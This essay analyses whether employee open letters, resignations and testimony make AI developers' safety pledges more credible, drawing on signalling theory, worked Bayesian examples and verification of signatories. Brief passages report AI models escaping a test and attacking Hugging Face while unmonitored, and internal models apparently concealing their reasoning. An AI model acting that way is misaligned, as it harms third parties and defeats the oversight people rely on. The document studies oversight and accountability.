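# Whether employee endorsement makes AI developers' safety commitments more credible

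## Safety pledges and what staff can tell outsiders about them

A few companies, known as developers or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments, researchers and the developers themselves fear that these models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or could act against their operators' instructions. Developers respond partly with safety pledges, which are public statements that they will or will not do something to limit risk.

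Outsiders can rarely see whether a developer does what it promised, so they look to its employees, who sign open letters, vouch for their employer, answer internal surveys, object, and sometimes resign. Employees endorse a pledge, a policy or their employer's conduct when they publicly or measurably support it. How much an endorsement should raise an outsider's trust in a pledge depends on what the pledge is, what the employees know about it, and whether they are endorsing the pledge itself.

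### Promises to governments and safety frameworks

Some developers make their pledges to a government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments that seven companies accepted in July 2023 and nine more accepted later. The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways to tell AI-made audio and images from real ones, public reports on what their models can and cannot do, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market and set no penalty for breaking the commitments,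 which the companies intended to keep until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. On the day of the announcement, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The signatories agreed to have safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. These controls go further than the 2023 pledges, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not name a common auditor or a single way of testing.

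The other main form is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer describes dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and promises specific protections once a model has one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model is at "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model is at "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI promises safeguards even during development, whatever its plans for release. On 1 September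 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Frameworks can include promises that would be very expensive to keep. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight include conditions for halting its development. In some places, frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice.

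### Why outsiders cannot easily check

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing exactly how a developer thinks a model could help with a chemical weapon would help people trying to build one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and conclude that publication alone can never settle whether a developer's claims are true. They write that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some models run only inside the company, so nobody else can test them. When a developer lets an outside assessor in, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Outsiders can't learn much from the government either, since the US withholds its own rules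 for advanced models, as Nolan (2026) described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI later admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's published policy. The remedy was also hard for them to check. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, but its source was OpenAI.

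### How sixteen companies did on their White House commitments

Public documents still allow a partial check of whether companies keep their pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording, and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

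The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed that September. Scores varied just as widely between commitments. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%. The average for marking AI-made audio and images was 92.2%, but companies that made no such models got those points automatically; the eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

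The scores are evidence that companies keep their pledges unevenly, but weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public documentation, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores the same as one that does nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Several signatories barely develop models, so a promise about weights hardly applied to them. The commitments were also worded so loosely that a company could earn a point while working against the same goal elsewhere. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores run only to the end of 2024, so they predate most of the models and several of the frameworks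 now in use.

One indicator directly concerns employees. It covers the companies' commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse and harm. Wang and colleagues gave the point only if a company identified such a team and documented that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google and Inflection earned the point, but OpenAI, the top scorer overall, did not. Members of a safety team know well whether it has the people, money and power to stop something, which is very hard to learn from a company's website.

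### Sincere, credible, kept

A pledge's sincerity, its credibility and whether it was kept are easy to confuse. A pledge is sincere if, at the time they make it, its makers intend to keep it. It is credible if an informed outsider has good reason to expect the developer to keep it. It was kept if the developer did what it promised whenever the circumstances covered by the pledge arose.

A safety pledge can be sincere without being very credible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. The people who wrote the framework may have been sincere about the safeguards, but an outsider who expects a race between developers still has reason to wonder whether they will last.

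A legally backed pledge may be fairly credible without being sincere, since California's statute gives even a manager who never believed in the company's framework a reason to follow it. A company can also keep a pledge that requires no sacrifice. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards anyway. An outsider can learn little from such a record about how the same company would treat a promise that went against its interests.

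Disputes about safety pledges often mix questions of conduct with questions of honesty. Late in 2026 California sued OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* summarised the suit as alleging that the company misled the public and knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. Both claims are so far only allegations. The one about safeguards concerns conduct, while the one about misleading the public concerns honesty and needs evidence of what people inside the company knew and meant.

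### What employees know, and what they do not

Employees may see test results that the company has not published. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely, and that some of those models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but if it is right, outsiders would want to know this before trusting a framework built on tests and monitoring. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote, "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else." OpenAI had already fired all three from its safety and alignment work, so they had a grievance. Two of them also had first-hand knowledge of the Hugging Face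 incident. Balesni took part in the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which investigated from outside.

Employees can also know about a company's resources and internal arguments. Brundage and colleagues list the non-public information that a serious auditor would need: the insides of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records, and interviews with staff. Some employee already has access to each of these. Brundage and colleagues also describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product launches on time. Safety frameworks won't mention this pressure, but the people under it will almost certainly notice it.

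Most of a developer's employees, however, are not directly involved in its safety work. They include salespeople, recruiters, lawyers, and engineers who work on chips or billing, and a recruiter may know little more about a biological weapons test than a careful reader of the company's reports. Good security further limits what employees know. In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to give access to model weights only to staff whose jobs require it, and keeping this pledge leaves most employees less able to vouch for the company's other pledges. If nobody monitors a model, as at OpenAI in July 2026, even insiders may not know what it did.

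Even well-placed staff cannot know some things. They can watch what the chief executive does and hear what he says in meetings, but they still have to infer his intentions, though with a closer view than outsiders have. They do not know what a rival will release next year. They also cannot have seen the company keep a promise that it has not yet had to act on. Before Astra, OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level, so until September 2026 no employee could report from experience how the company behaves when that part of the framework applies. Employee testimony about a promise to halt is mostly a forecast, and it deserves the weight of a forecast by someone who knows the people involved.

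### Four things that staff can endorse

What employees endorse matters as much as how many of them sign. They can endorse their employer's own pledge, their employer's leaders, a request to government, or a rival's pledge, but only the first is direct evidence about the employer's pledge. The wording of that endorsement also matters. Any outsider with the right training could say that a policy is good, but only an insider can report first-hand that staff ran the tests the policy requires and that the launch waited for the results.

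Staff support for a company's leaders is indirect evidence of whether its safety pledges are sincere. When most of OpenAI's staff demanded the return of their dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, their letter was about who should run the company. Staff who trust a leader may well think he keeps his word, which would bear on whether he means his pledges. But they may also support him because they want stability, like the direction of the products, or fear for the value of their shares. An outsider who sees only the signatures cannot tell these motives apart, and the signatories may not have thought about safety pledges.

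Most staff letters so far have endorsed a request to government or a set of demands. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which staff from the largest AI companies urged the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Signing such a letter does not vouch for any company's safety framework. It could be read as a mild warning, since people who thought the companies' own promises sufficient would have less reason to ask for government action. But employees can believe that their employer means its pledge and also believe that the pledge will not survive competition unless the law binds every company. The 2023 commitments were explicitly a stopgap until regulation arrived, and executives make similar requests. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that in November 2026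 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt a dangerous model.

Employees who praise a rival developer's pledge have the technical skill to judge whether a threshold is strict or a safeguard feasible, and their praise isn't biased by a salary from the rival. An OpenAI researcher, however, has no more access to Anthropic's unpublished tests, budgets and internal arguments than other outsiders have. Her endorsement can be evidence that the pledge is worth making, but she relies on roughly the same public documents as everyone else to judge whether Anthropic means it or is keeping it.

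## When an endorsement should change an outsider's mind

An endorsement should raise an outsider's estimate of a pledge only if employees would have been less likely to give it had the pledge been empty. A staff letter that would have appeared either way is no evidence for the pledge, however many people signed it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a message from a better-informed person meets this condition. This depends on whether the two sides want similar things and on what the sender would lose by sending a false message.

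### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for its maker, whether true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. Here the sender would be an employee, and the receiver a regulator or customer deciding how far to rely on a pledge. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender never reports exactly what she knows, only a range that contains it. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the more the receiver can learn from her message.

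Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through a small example that fits staff endorsements well. Suppose a pledge's true strength is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The outsider wants her trust to equal the true strength, while the employee wants it to be 3/16 higher, perhaps because the employee owns shares. If the outsider believed every report, an employee who knew the strength was 0 would report 1/4, because the employee's preferred level of trust, 3/16, is closer to 1/4 than to 0. The outsider therefore can't take every exact report at face value.

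A vaguer report can sometimes be credible. Suppose the employee can say only "weak" (0 or 1/4) or "strong" (1/2 or 3/4). The difficult case is an employee who knows the strength is 1/4 but would like trust of 7/16. If all four strengths are equally likely, the outsider responds to "weak" with trust of 1/8 and to "strong" with 5/8. Since 5/8 is closer to 7/16, she lies and the message loses its value. But if 1/4 and 3/4 are each four times as likely as 0 and 1/2, the two levels of trust become 0.2 and 0.7. Now 0.2 is slightly closer, so she tells the truth. Her credibility therefore depends on how likely each strength is, even when her bias stays the same.

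If both sides want exactly the same thing, the sender can be completely honest. If the sender wants the same response whatever the facts are, and the receiver can only answer yes or no, talk alone carries no information. An employee who wants the public to trust her company regardless of what she has seen is in this second position. Most employees are probably somewhere in between, because a dangerous model would threaten them as much as anyone, but they also have jobs and shares to think of.

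Even a biased employee can give useful information by comparing an employer's pledges. Wolitzky presents a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good he sells, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. When he names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, staff who would praise their employer regardless might still rank its pledges honestly, and an outsider could learn more from the ranking than from the praise. As Wolitzky notes, the result is fragile, because a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine which one the seller names. An engineer whose team exists to carry out one of the pledges has a similar preference for that pledge.

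### Costs that separate the sincere from the insincere

Cost can make a message more believable, but only if the cost differs between honest and dishonest senders. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can recognise productive applicants before hiring them. In his example, some applicants would produce 1 and others 2, and each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

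A less productive applicant who buys the education is left with 2 − y*, which is worse than 1 if y* is above 1, so he doesn't buy it. A more productive applicant is left with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2, so he buys it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, although education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost everyone the same, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* uses "burn money" for spending whose cost does not vary with what the sender knows.

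A costly signal is an act that would cost an insincere party more than a sincere one. Spence counts psychic costs and time as well as money. An employee who signs a statement she believes to be false has to live with a bad conscience and with colleagues who know the facts, and she risks her reputation if the company later breaks the pledge. An employee who believes the statement expects few of these problems. The time spent drafting the letter is not evidence of sincerity, because it is the same for both.

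Resignation separates believers from doubters in a slightly different way. Both may lose the same salary by leaving, but someone who expects the company to keep its pledge has much less reason to leave over it. Spence also points out that a signal can be informative about one quality and useless for another. An engineer who resigns over a military contract gives up a lot and is very likely sincere, but an outsider still learns little about whether the company will delay a dangerous release.

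### Signals from AI developers

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this way of thinking to AI companies. "Beneficence signaling" covers all the ways developers can express that their technology and their way of working are good for society. These include ethics principles, press releases, and anything else outsiders can observe, whether or not the company meant it as a message. Statements of good intent inform people only if the companies that make them also tend to behave accordingly. Outsiders can also learn from what companies leave unsaid, so the lack of a letter from staff can be informative.

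Rosenstock asks how easily someone could fake a signal. A gazelle that sees a predator may jump high into the air, which a slow gazelle can't do convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. An anonymous statement that a company takes safety seriously is easy to fake, like the frog's colours. A named security engineer's statement that a promised control was in place by a certain date is harder to fake, since dozens of colleagues would know if she were wrong. Rosenstock regards a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same thing, and cites a mathematical model in which either one allows cooperation to develop. The model also requires the same parties to meet repeatedly. Employees who speak about their company year after year come closer to this than those who sign once and leave.

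CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) for policymakers who need to judge what governments and companies intend to do with AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through, and it describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in public, for example to test models, so that backing down becomes embarrassing.
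- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start, as when someone pays for large testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** come later and continue, as with regular verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. One of CSET's examples is investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Tying hands fits Spence's condition best, because only a company that breaks its promise is penalized, provided someone notices. Sunk costs fit it less clearly, since sincere and insincere companies both spend the money. They distinguish sincere companies only if the spending is worth more to a company that means to follow through. A testing laboratory, for example, is more useful to a company that intends to test. Staff endorsement mostly resembles tying hands. The signatories risk their reputations on the pledge,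 and a company that advertises their support will have to explain any breach to them.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), a study in international relations, developed two of the four kinds, installment and reducible costs, and tested all four in experiments. Each kind could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. But the experiments measured what persuades people, and people can be persuaded by a signal that shouldn't persuade them.

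CSET also applied its scheme to chatbot makers. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the race that ChatGPT may have set off and praised Anthropic for at first holding back its chatbot Claude. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The Decoder relays a New Yorker report, based on one source, that Altman tried to force her off the board in a dispute over the paper. If that is true, her statement put her board seat at risk, although it concerned the conduct of companies and not whether OpenAI would keep a particular pledge.

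CSET warns that signals sent together can contradict each other. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a detailed account of the model's risks. Researchers received the account well, but it had less effect as a sign of the company's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. A staff letter could also have less effect if the company's conduct in the same months contradicts it.

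### Putting numbers on an endorsement

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the effect of an endorsement explicit. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the company will keep a pledge, divided by the probability of the evidence if it won't. Odds of x to 1 mean a probability of x/(x + 1), so odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%.

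Take an outsider who starts at even odds. Every probability in the table is invented, and serves only to show how the rule works.

| What might happen | Probability if the company will keep the pledge | Probability if it will not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write a letter endorsing the pledge | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
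| Staff sign a letter that the company welcomes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| A researcher resigns and cites the pledge | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 17% | 56% |

The first letter is one and a half times as likely if the company will keep its pledge as if it won't, which raises the probability that it will from 50% to 60%. The second letter barely changes the estimate, because staff would probably have signed it either way. Refusing is awkward when management wants a letter, so people who doubt the pledge sign along with those who believe in it.

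The resignation is unlikely whether the company will keep the pledge or break it, but it moves the estimate most because it is five times as likely if the company will break it. The ratio of 0.2 applies only to a resignation that names the pledge as the reason. Ordinary departures have a ratio near 1, so they should barely change an outsider's estimate.

The last column shows the outsider's estimate when employees don't act. If staff decline to sign a letter that management wanted, her estimate falls to 33%, whereas their signatures would have raised it by only 3 points. A year without a resignation in protest raises her estimate only from 50% to 56%, because most employees of a company that will break its word don't resign either.

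The outsider's starting point also matters. The first letter would take a sceptic who began at 10% to about 14%, and someone who began at 90% to about 93%. They would still disagree about the company while agreeing on how strong the letter is as evidence. Most arguments over staff letters are about the ratio, with one person thinking employees would have spoken up if the pledge were hollow and another thinking they would have signed regardless.

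The ratio also doesn't stay fixed. Rosenstock applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. If governments or customers began to reward companies for staff endorsements, companies would start asking for them, and letters of the first kind in the table would gradually become letters of the second kind. An outsider who still added 10 points for each letter would be using a ratio from before companies collected signatures.

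### Why fifty signatures are not fifty pieces of evidence

An outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios of employees' signatures only if, once we fix whether the company will keep the pledge, one employee's signature makes another's no more likely. Employees of one company attend the same briefings, read the same internal messages, and can often see who has already signed, so multiplying can overstate the evidence. For example, if each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is very weak evidence, multiplying the ratios of fifty signatures gives about 117 to 1. That would raise the outsider's confidence that the company will keep the pledge from 50% to more than 99%.

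An invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose all the staff know about the pledge comes from one briefing by management. The briefing is reassuring with probability 0.6 if the company will keep the pledge and 0.4 if it will not. An employee signs with probability 0.8 after a reassuring briefing and 0.5 after a worrying one. The probability that she signs is then:

- 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 if the company will keep the pledge;
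- 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 if it will not.

Her signature has a ratio of 0.68/0.62, or about 1.1, as before. If ten employees are asked and all sign, their combined ratio is about 1.49. If fifty are asked and all sign, it is 1.50, so the last forty signatures add almost nothing. The ratio cannot go higher because the signatures can show at most that the briefing was reassuring, and a reassuring briefing has a ratio of only 0.6/0.4. The estimate therefore cannot rise above 60%.

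Multiplying the ratios for the signatures also ignores the people who declined. Even if employees decide independently, suppose each signs with probability 0.55 if the company will keep the pledge and 0.5 if it will not. Each signature again has a ratio of 1.1, but each refusal has a ratio of 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. If a hundred people were asked and fifty signed, the combined ratio is about 0.6, and the estimate falls from 50% to 38%, whereas counting only the signatures would raise it to about 99%.

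A few signatories with separate knowledge can provide stronger evidence than many who share the same information. A letter might be signed by someone who ran the tests, someone who controls the computing budget, and someone who sat in the launch meetings. If each has independent information with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they raise an estimate of 50% to 77%. Fifty people who attended the same briefing could raise it much less.

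Employees should ideally give their views separately. Wolitzky describes a case in which a receiver consults several informed senders and can answer any disagreement with a response that all of them dislike. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, because a sender who lies alone causes a disagreement and suffers for it. Wolitzky adds that it isn't necessarily realistic to assume such a response exists, and an outsider may have no way to punish a company's staff for disagreeing. Still, a jointly drafted letter hides the disagreements that this case relies on, because the employees settle their differences in private and the outsider can't see what each would have written alone.

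### Sincere staff and company conduct

Even an outsider who is certain that every signatory is honest must still infer what the company will do from what its staff believe. Rosenstock discusses this gap in ethics principles, where the people who assert them may report their own intentions truthfully, but the document may still be useless as a signal of how the company will behave unless something inside or outside the company ties its conduct to their words.

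Staff letters are usually limited evidence of what a company will do, because most of the people who sign do not decide whether to release a model. Executives and boards do, under pressure from investors and competitors. The signatories may be right about what the chief executive intends today, but he may change his mind or lose his job. They can also truthfully endorse a framework that has an exception for rivals' releases, as OpenAI's does, knowing that the company may use the exception.

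Evidence that a company's leaders are sincere can raise an outsider's confidence in a pledge only so far. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company keeps its pledge 70% of the time if its leaders are sincere and 30% of the time if they are not, and that sincere and insincere leaders are equally common. The outsider starts with a 50% estimate that the company will keep the pledge. A letter from people who work closely with the leaders persuades her that they are 90% likely to be sincere, which raises her estimate to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. If the letter removed all doubt about the leaders, she would reach 70%, and more signatures vouching for their character couldn't take her higher. For that she would need evidence about other things, such as whether the law or the board would stop the leaders from breaking the pledge.

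An endorsement is better evidence that a company will keep its pledge when the signatory has power over the outcome. A head of safety who can block a release, and who says publicly that she will block one that fails its tests, is describing her own future conduct. Ordinary staff can have some power as a group if the company would struggle to replace them. Besides being evidence that the company will keep its pledge, their endorsement may then make it more likely to do so, because breaking the pledge would anger people it needs. How much this adds depends on what they would do after a breach, and outsiders can't learn that from a letter that only praises the pledge.

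### Whether a free signature is worthless

Some employee letters should hardly change an outsider's mind. If management wants the letter, the text is vague and the signatories' shares gain value from public trust, employees give up nothing by signing. A company with empty promises could then get its staff to sign about as easily as a company that meant to keep them.

Employee endorsements are not always cheap talk, because signing can have consequences for the employee and some statements can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Staff statements fall at many points between the two. "Our company is committed to safety" is close to cheap talk. "We completed the biological tests before the March release" is much closer to verifiable disclosure,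 because a colleague, an auditor or a court could show it to be false.

Crawford and Sobel showed that statements can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing to make them, as long as the speaker's and listener's interests overlap enough. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a staff letter as evidence depends only on how much more likely staff are to write it if the pledge is good than if it is bad. If they are one and a half times as likely, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, whether the letter took them a minute or cost them their bonuses. The two probabilities might differ, for example, because staff who lie stand to lose a lot, or because employees don't want the company to do something dangerous.

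An expensive signal is not necessarily informative. A company could spend a fortune on a conference where its staff praise its safety work, but the spending would not be evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would gain as much from the conference at the same cost.

The objection does justify giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Staff who want the public to trust their company have little reason to volunteer a weakness. If they write that they trust the pledge to protect model weights but doubt the pledge to halt development, the outsider can give that doubt more weight than she would give praise. The admission also makes their praise somewhat more believable, since it shows that they don't approve of everything.

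How informative endorsements are also depends on how outsiders treat them. Every cheap-talk model has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages and the sender has no reason to make them meaningful. If regulators and journalists dismissed all staff letters as public relations, employees with something precise to report would have little reason to write them, and most of the letters that still appeared would deserve to be dismissed.

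## Who counts as an employee

Outsiders cannot judge how strong a staff letter is as evidence without knowing who could have signed it. Much of its value as evidence therefore depends on choices the organisers make before anyone signs about who is eligible and how to verify and count signatories.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They added that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to back international work on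 the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They wanted only the means to carry out a slowdown if it became necessary, though news outlets such as ABC11 described the statement as a call for one. They did not vouch for any developer's safety pledge.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a file on GitHub, reproduces the public list as it stood on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, 867 with names and 267 anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. The list had 1,293 entries on the morning of 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, later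 put the number from OpenAI at 394.

The late signatures are weaker evidence than the early ones. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies after it went live, so anyone at those two companies who signed in August knew that management approved. Most of the 1,134 had presumably signed before then, though they may have known which of their bosses had also signed.

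No developer picked the signatories. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and that employees passed it around before publication. Whether someone signed must have depended partly on whether a colleague sent it to them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a blog post from the day after the statement was published, thezvi suspected that the effort had concentrated on senior people.

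The statement's subtitle describes the signatories as employees of "frontier AI companies", a phrase the organisers seem to have interpreted broadly. The launch list includes people from Amazon, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and several start-ups, as well as a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that doesn't compete to build the most capable models. Nobody from xAI seems to have signed by launch, which thezvi found conspicuous. Without a fixed list of companies, nobody can say how many people were eligible, so a sign-on rate (the share of eligible people who signed) is meaningful only for individual companies.

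The statement's wording affects who signs as much as the rules do. Thezvi argues that the organisers said about as much as they could without losing signatories, partly by asking for preparation and avoiding words like "pause". Comments from some signatories show how widely their views varied. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. An outsider can infer from the signatures that all three support the request, but not that they agree about the danger.

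A few of the comments concern the signatories' own employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Hadfield had seen the pace of AI put pressure on developers to cut corners on safety. An outsider can learn more about whether safety pledges will survive competition from these two remarks than from the number of signatures, because each is an insider's observation about how competition affects safety.

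### We Will Not Be Divided

An earlier letter, *We Will Not Be Divided* (February 2026), was open to staff at fewer companies but defined staff more broadly, allowing both current and former employees of Google and OpenAI to sign. The signatories urged their leaders to stand with Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers also wanted staff at each company to know where staff at the other stood, so that neither company would give in for fear that the other was about to.

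The signatories were demanding something of their own employers and supporting a rival company's refusal. They could judge the rival's resolve only from outside, so their signatures are better evidence of what they would object to at their own companies than of whether the rival would keep refusing.

Admitting former employees made the total less useful for judging how many staff might refuse work. Someone who has left can show solidarity and may speak more freely, but she can't refuse to work on a surveillance project. An executive who wanted to know how many of his engineers might walk out would have had to subtract the former staff from the total.

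The organisers used email or documents to check that signatories worked, or had worked, at one of the companies. People could sign anonymously, and the organisers deleted the data of those who did. They also admitted that a false signature had got onto the list and that some people had signed twice without the organisers noticing.

### Checking people without exposing them

An organiser can check signatories by sending a link to an address at the company's domain. Opening the link shows that the person controls that mailbox. This rules out most pranksters, but it doesn't show what the person does at the company, or whether they are a permanent employee, a contractor or an intern. It can also put anonymous signatories at risk, because the email goes through the employer's mail system, where the employer may be able to see who received it.

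Signatories can use a badge, payslip or similar document to show where they work without going through the employer's system. But someone has to inspect the documents, a determined person can forge them, and they give the organiser more sensitive information than an email address would. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs open letters on AI, uses email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and human review. It marks a signature as verified only after a further step, such as contacting the signatory directly or finding a public declaration that they signed. Anonymous signatories can't make such a declaration.

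Organisers have good reason to delete the data they collect. IPTF, a privacy group connected with the Ethereum blockchain, reports that a Venezuelan legislator published the names and identity numbers of people who had signed a petition for a recall vote on President Hugo Chávez. Public-sector workers on the list lost their jobs in retaliation, and in 2018 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Venezuela responsible for the dismissals.

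Deleting signers' details after checking their employment makes duplicate signatures harder to catch. If an organiser verifies an anonymous employee and then deletes her details, he has nothing to compare with when she signs again. He can avoid this by using a secret key to turn each email address into a code, then keeping the code and deleting the address. The same address always produces the same code, so a second signature would show up. The key has to stay secret, because a company that obtained both the key and the codes could generate codes for everyone in its staff directory and see who had signed. A person who proves her employment by email the first time and by payslip the second would still get through, unless the organiser makes the code from her legal name in both cases.

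IPTF's own proposal removes the list. Signatories prove their eligibility against a separate record of credentials, can sign each petition only once, and appear in public only as part of a count. Outsiders would no longer have to trust the organiser to exclude duplicates, but without names to look up, they could not tell whether any of the employees who signed had run the tests.

Duplicate signatures hardly matter in a long letter. If one in twenty of the anonymous entries on the July launch list were a repeat, the total would fall by about 13, from 1,134 to roughly 1,121. Duplicates could matter a great deal in a short letter, such as the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which had six anonymous signatories out of 13, according to The Hill. When a prominent researcher's signature turns out to be false, readers start to doubt the other names, even if the count is off by only one.

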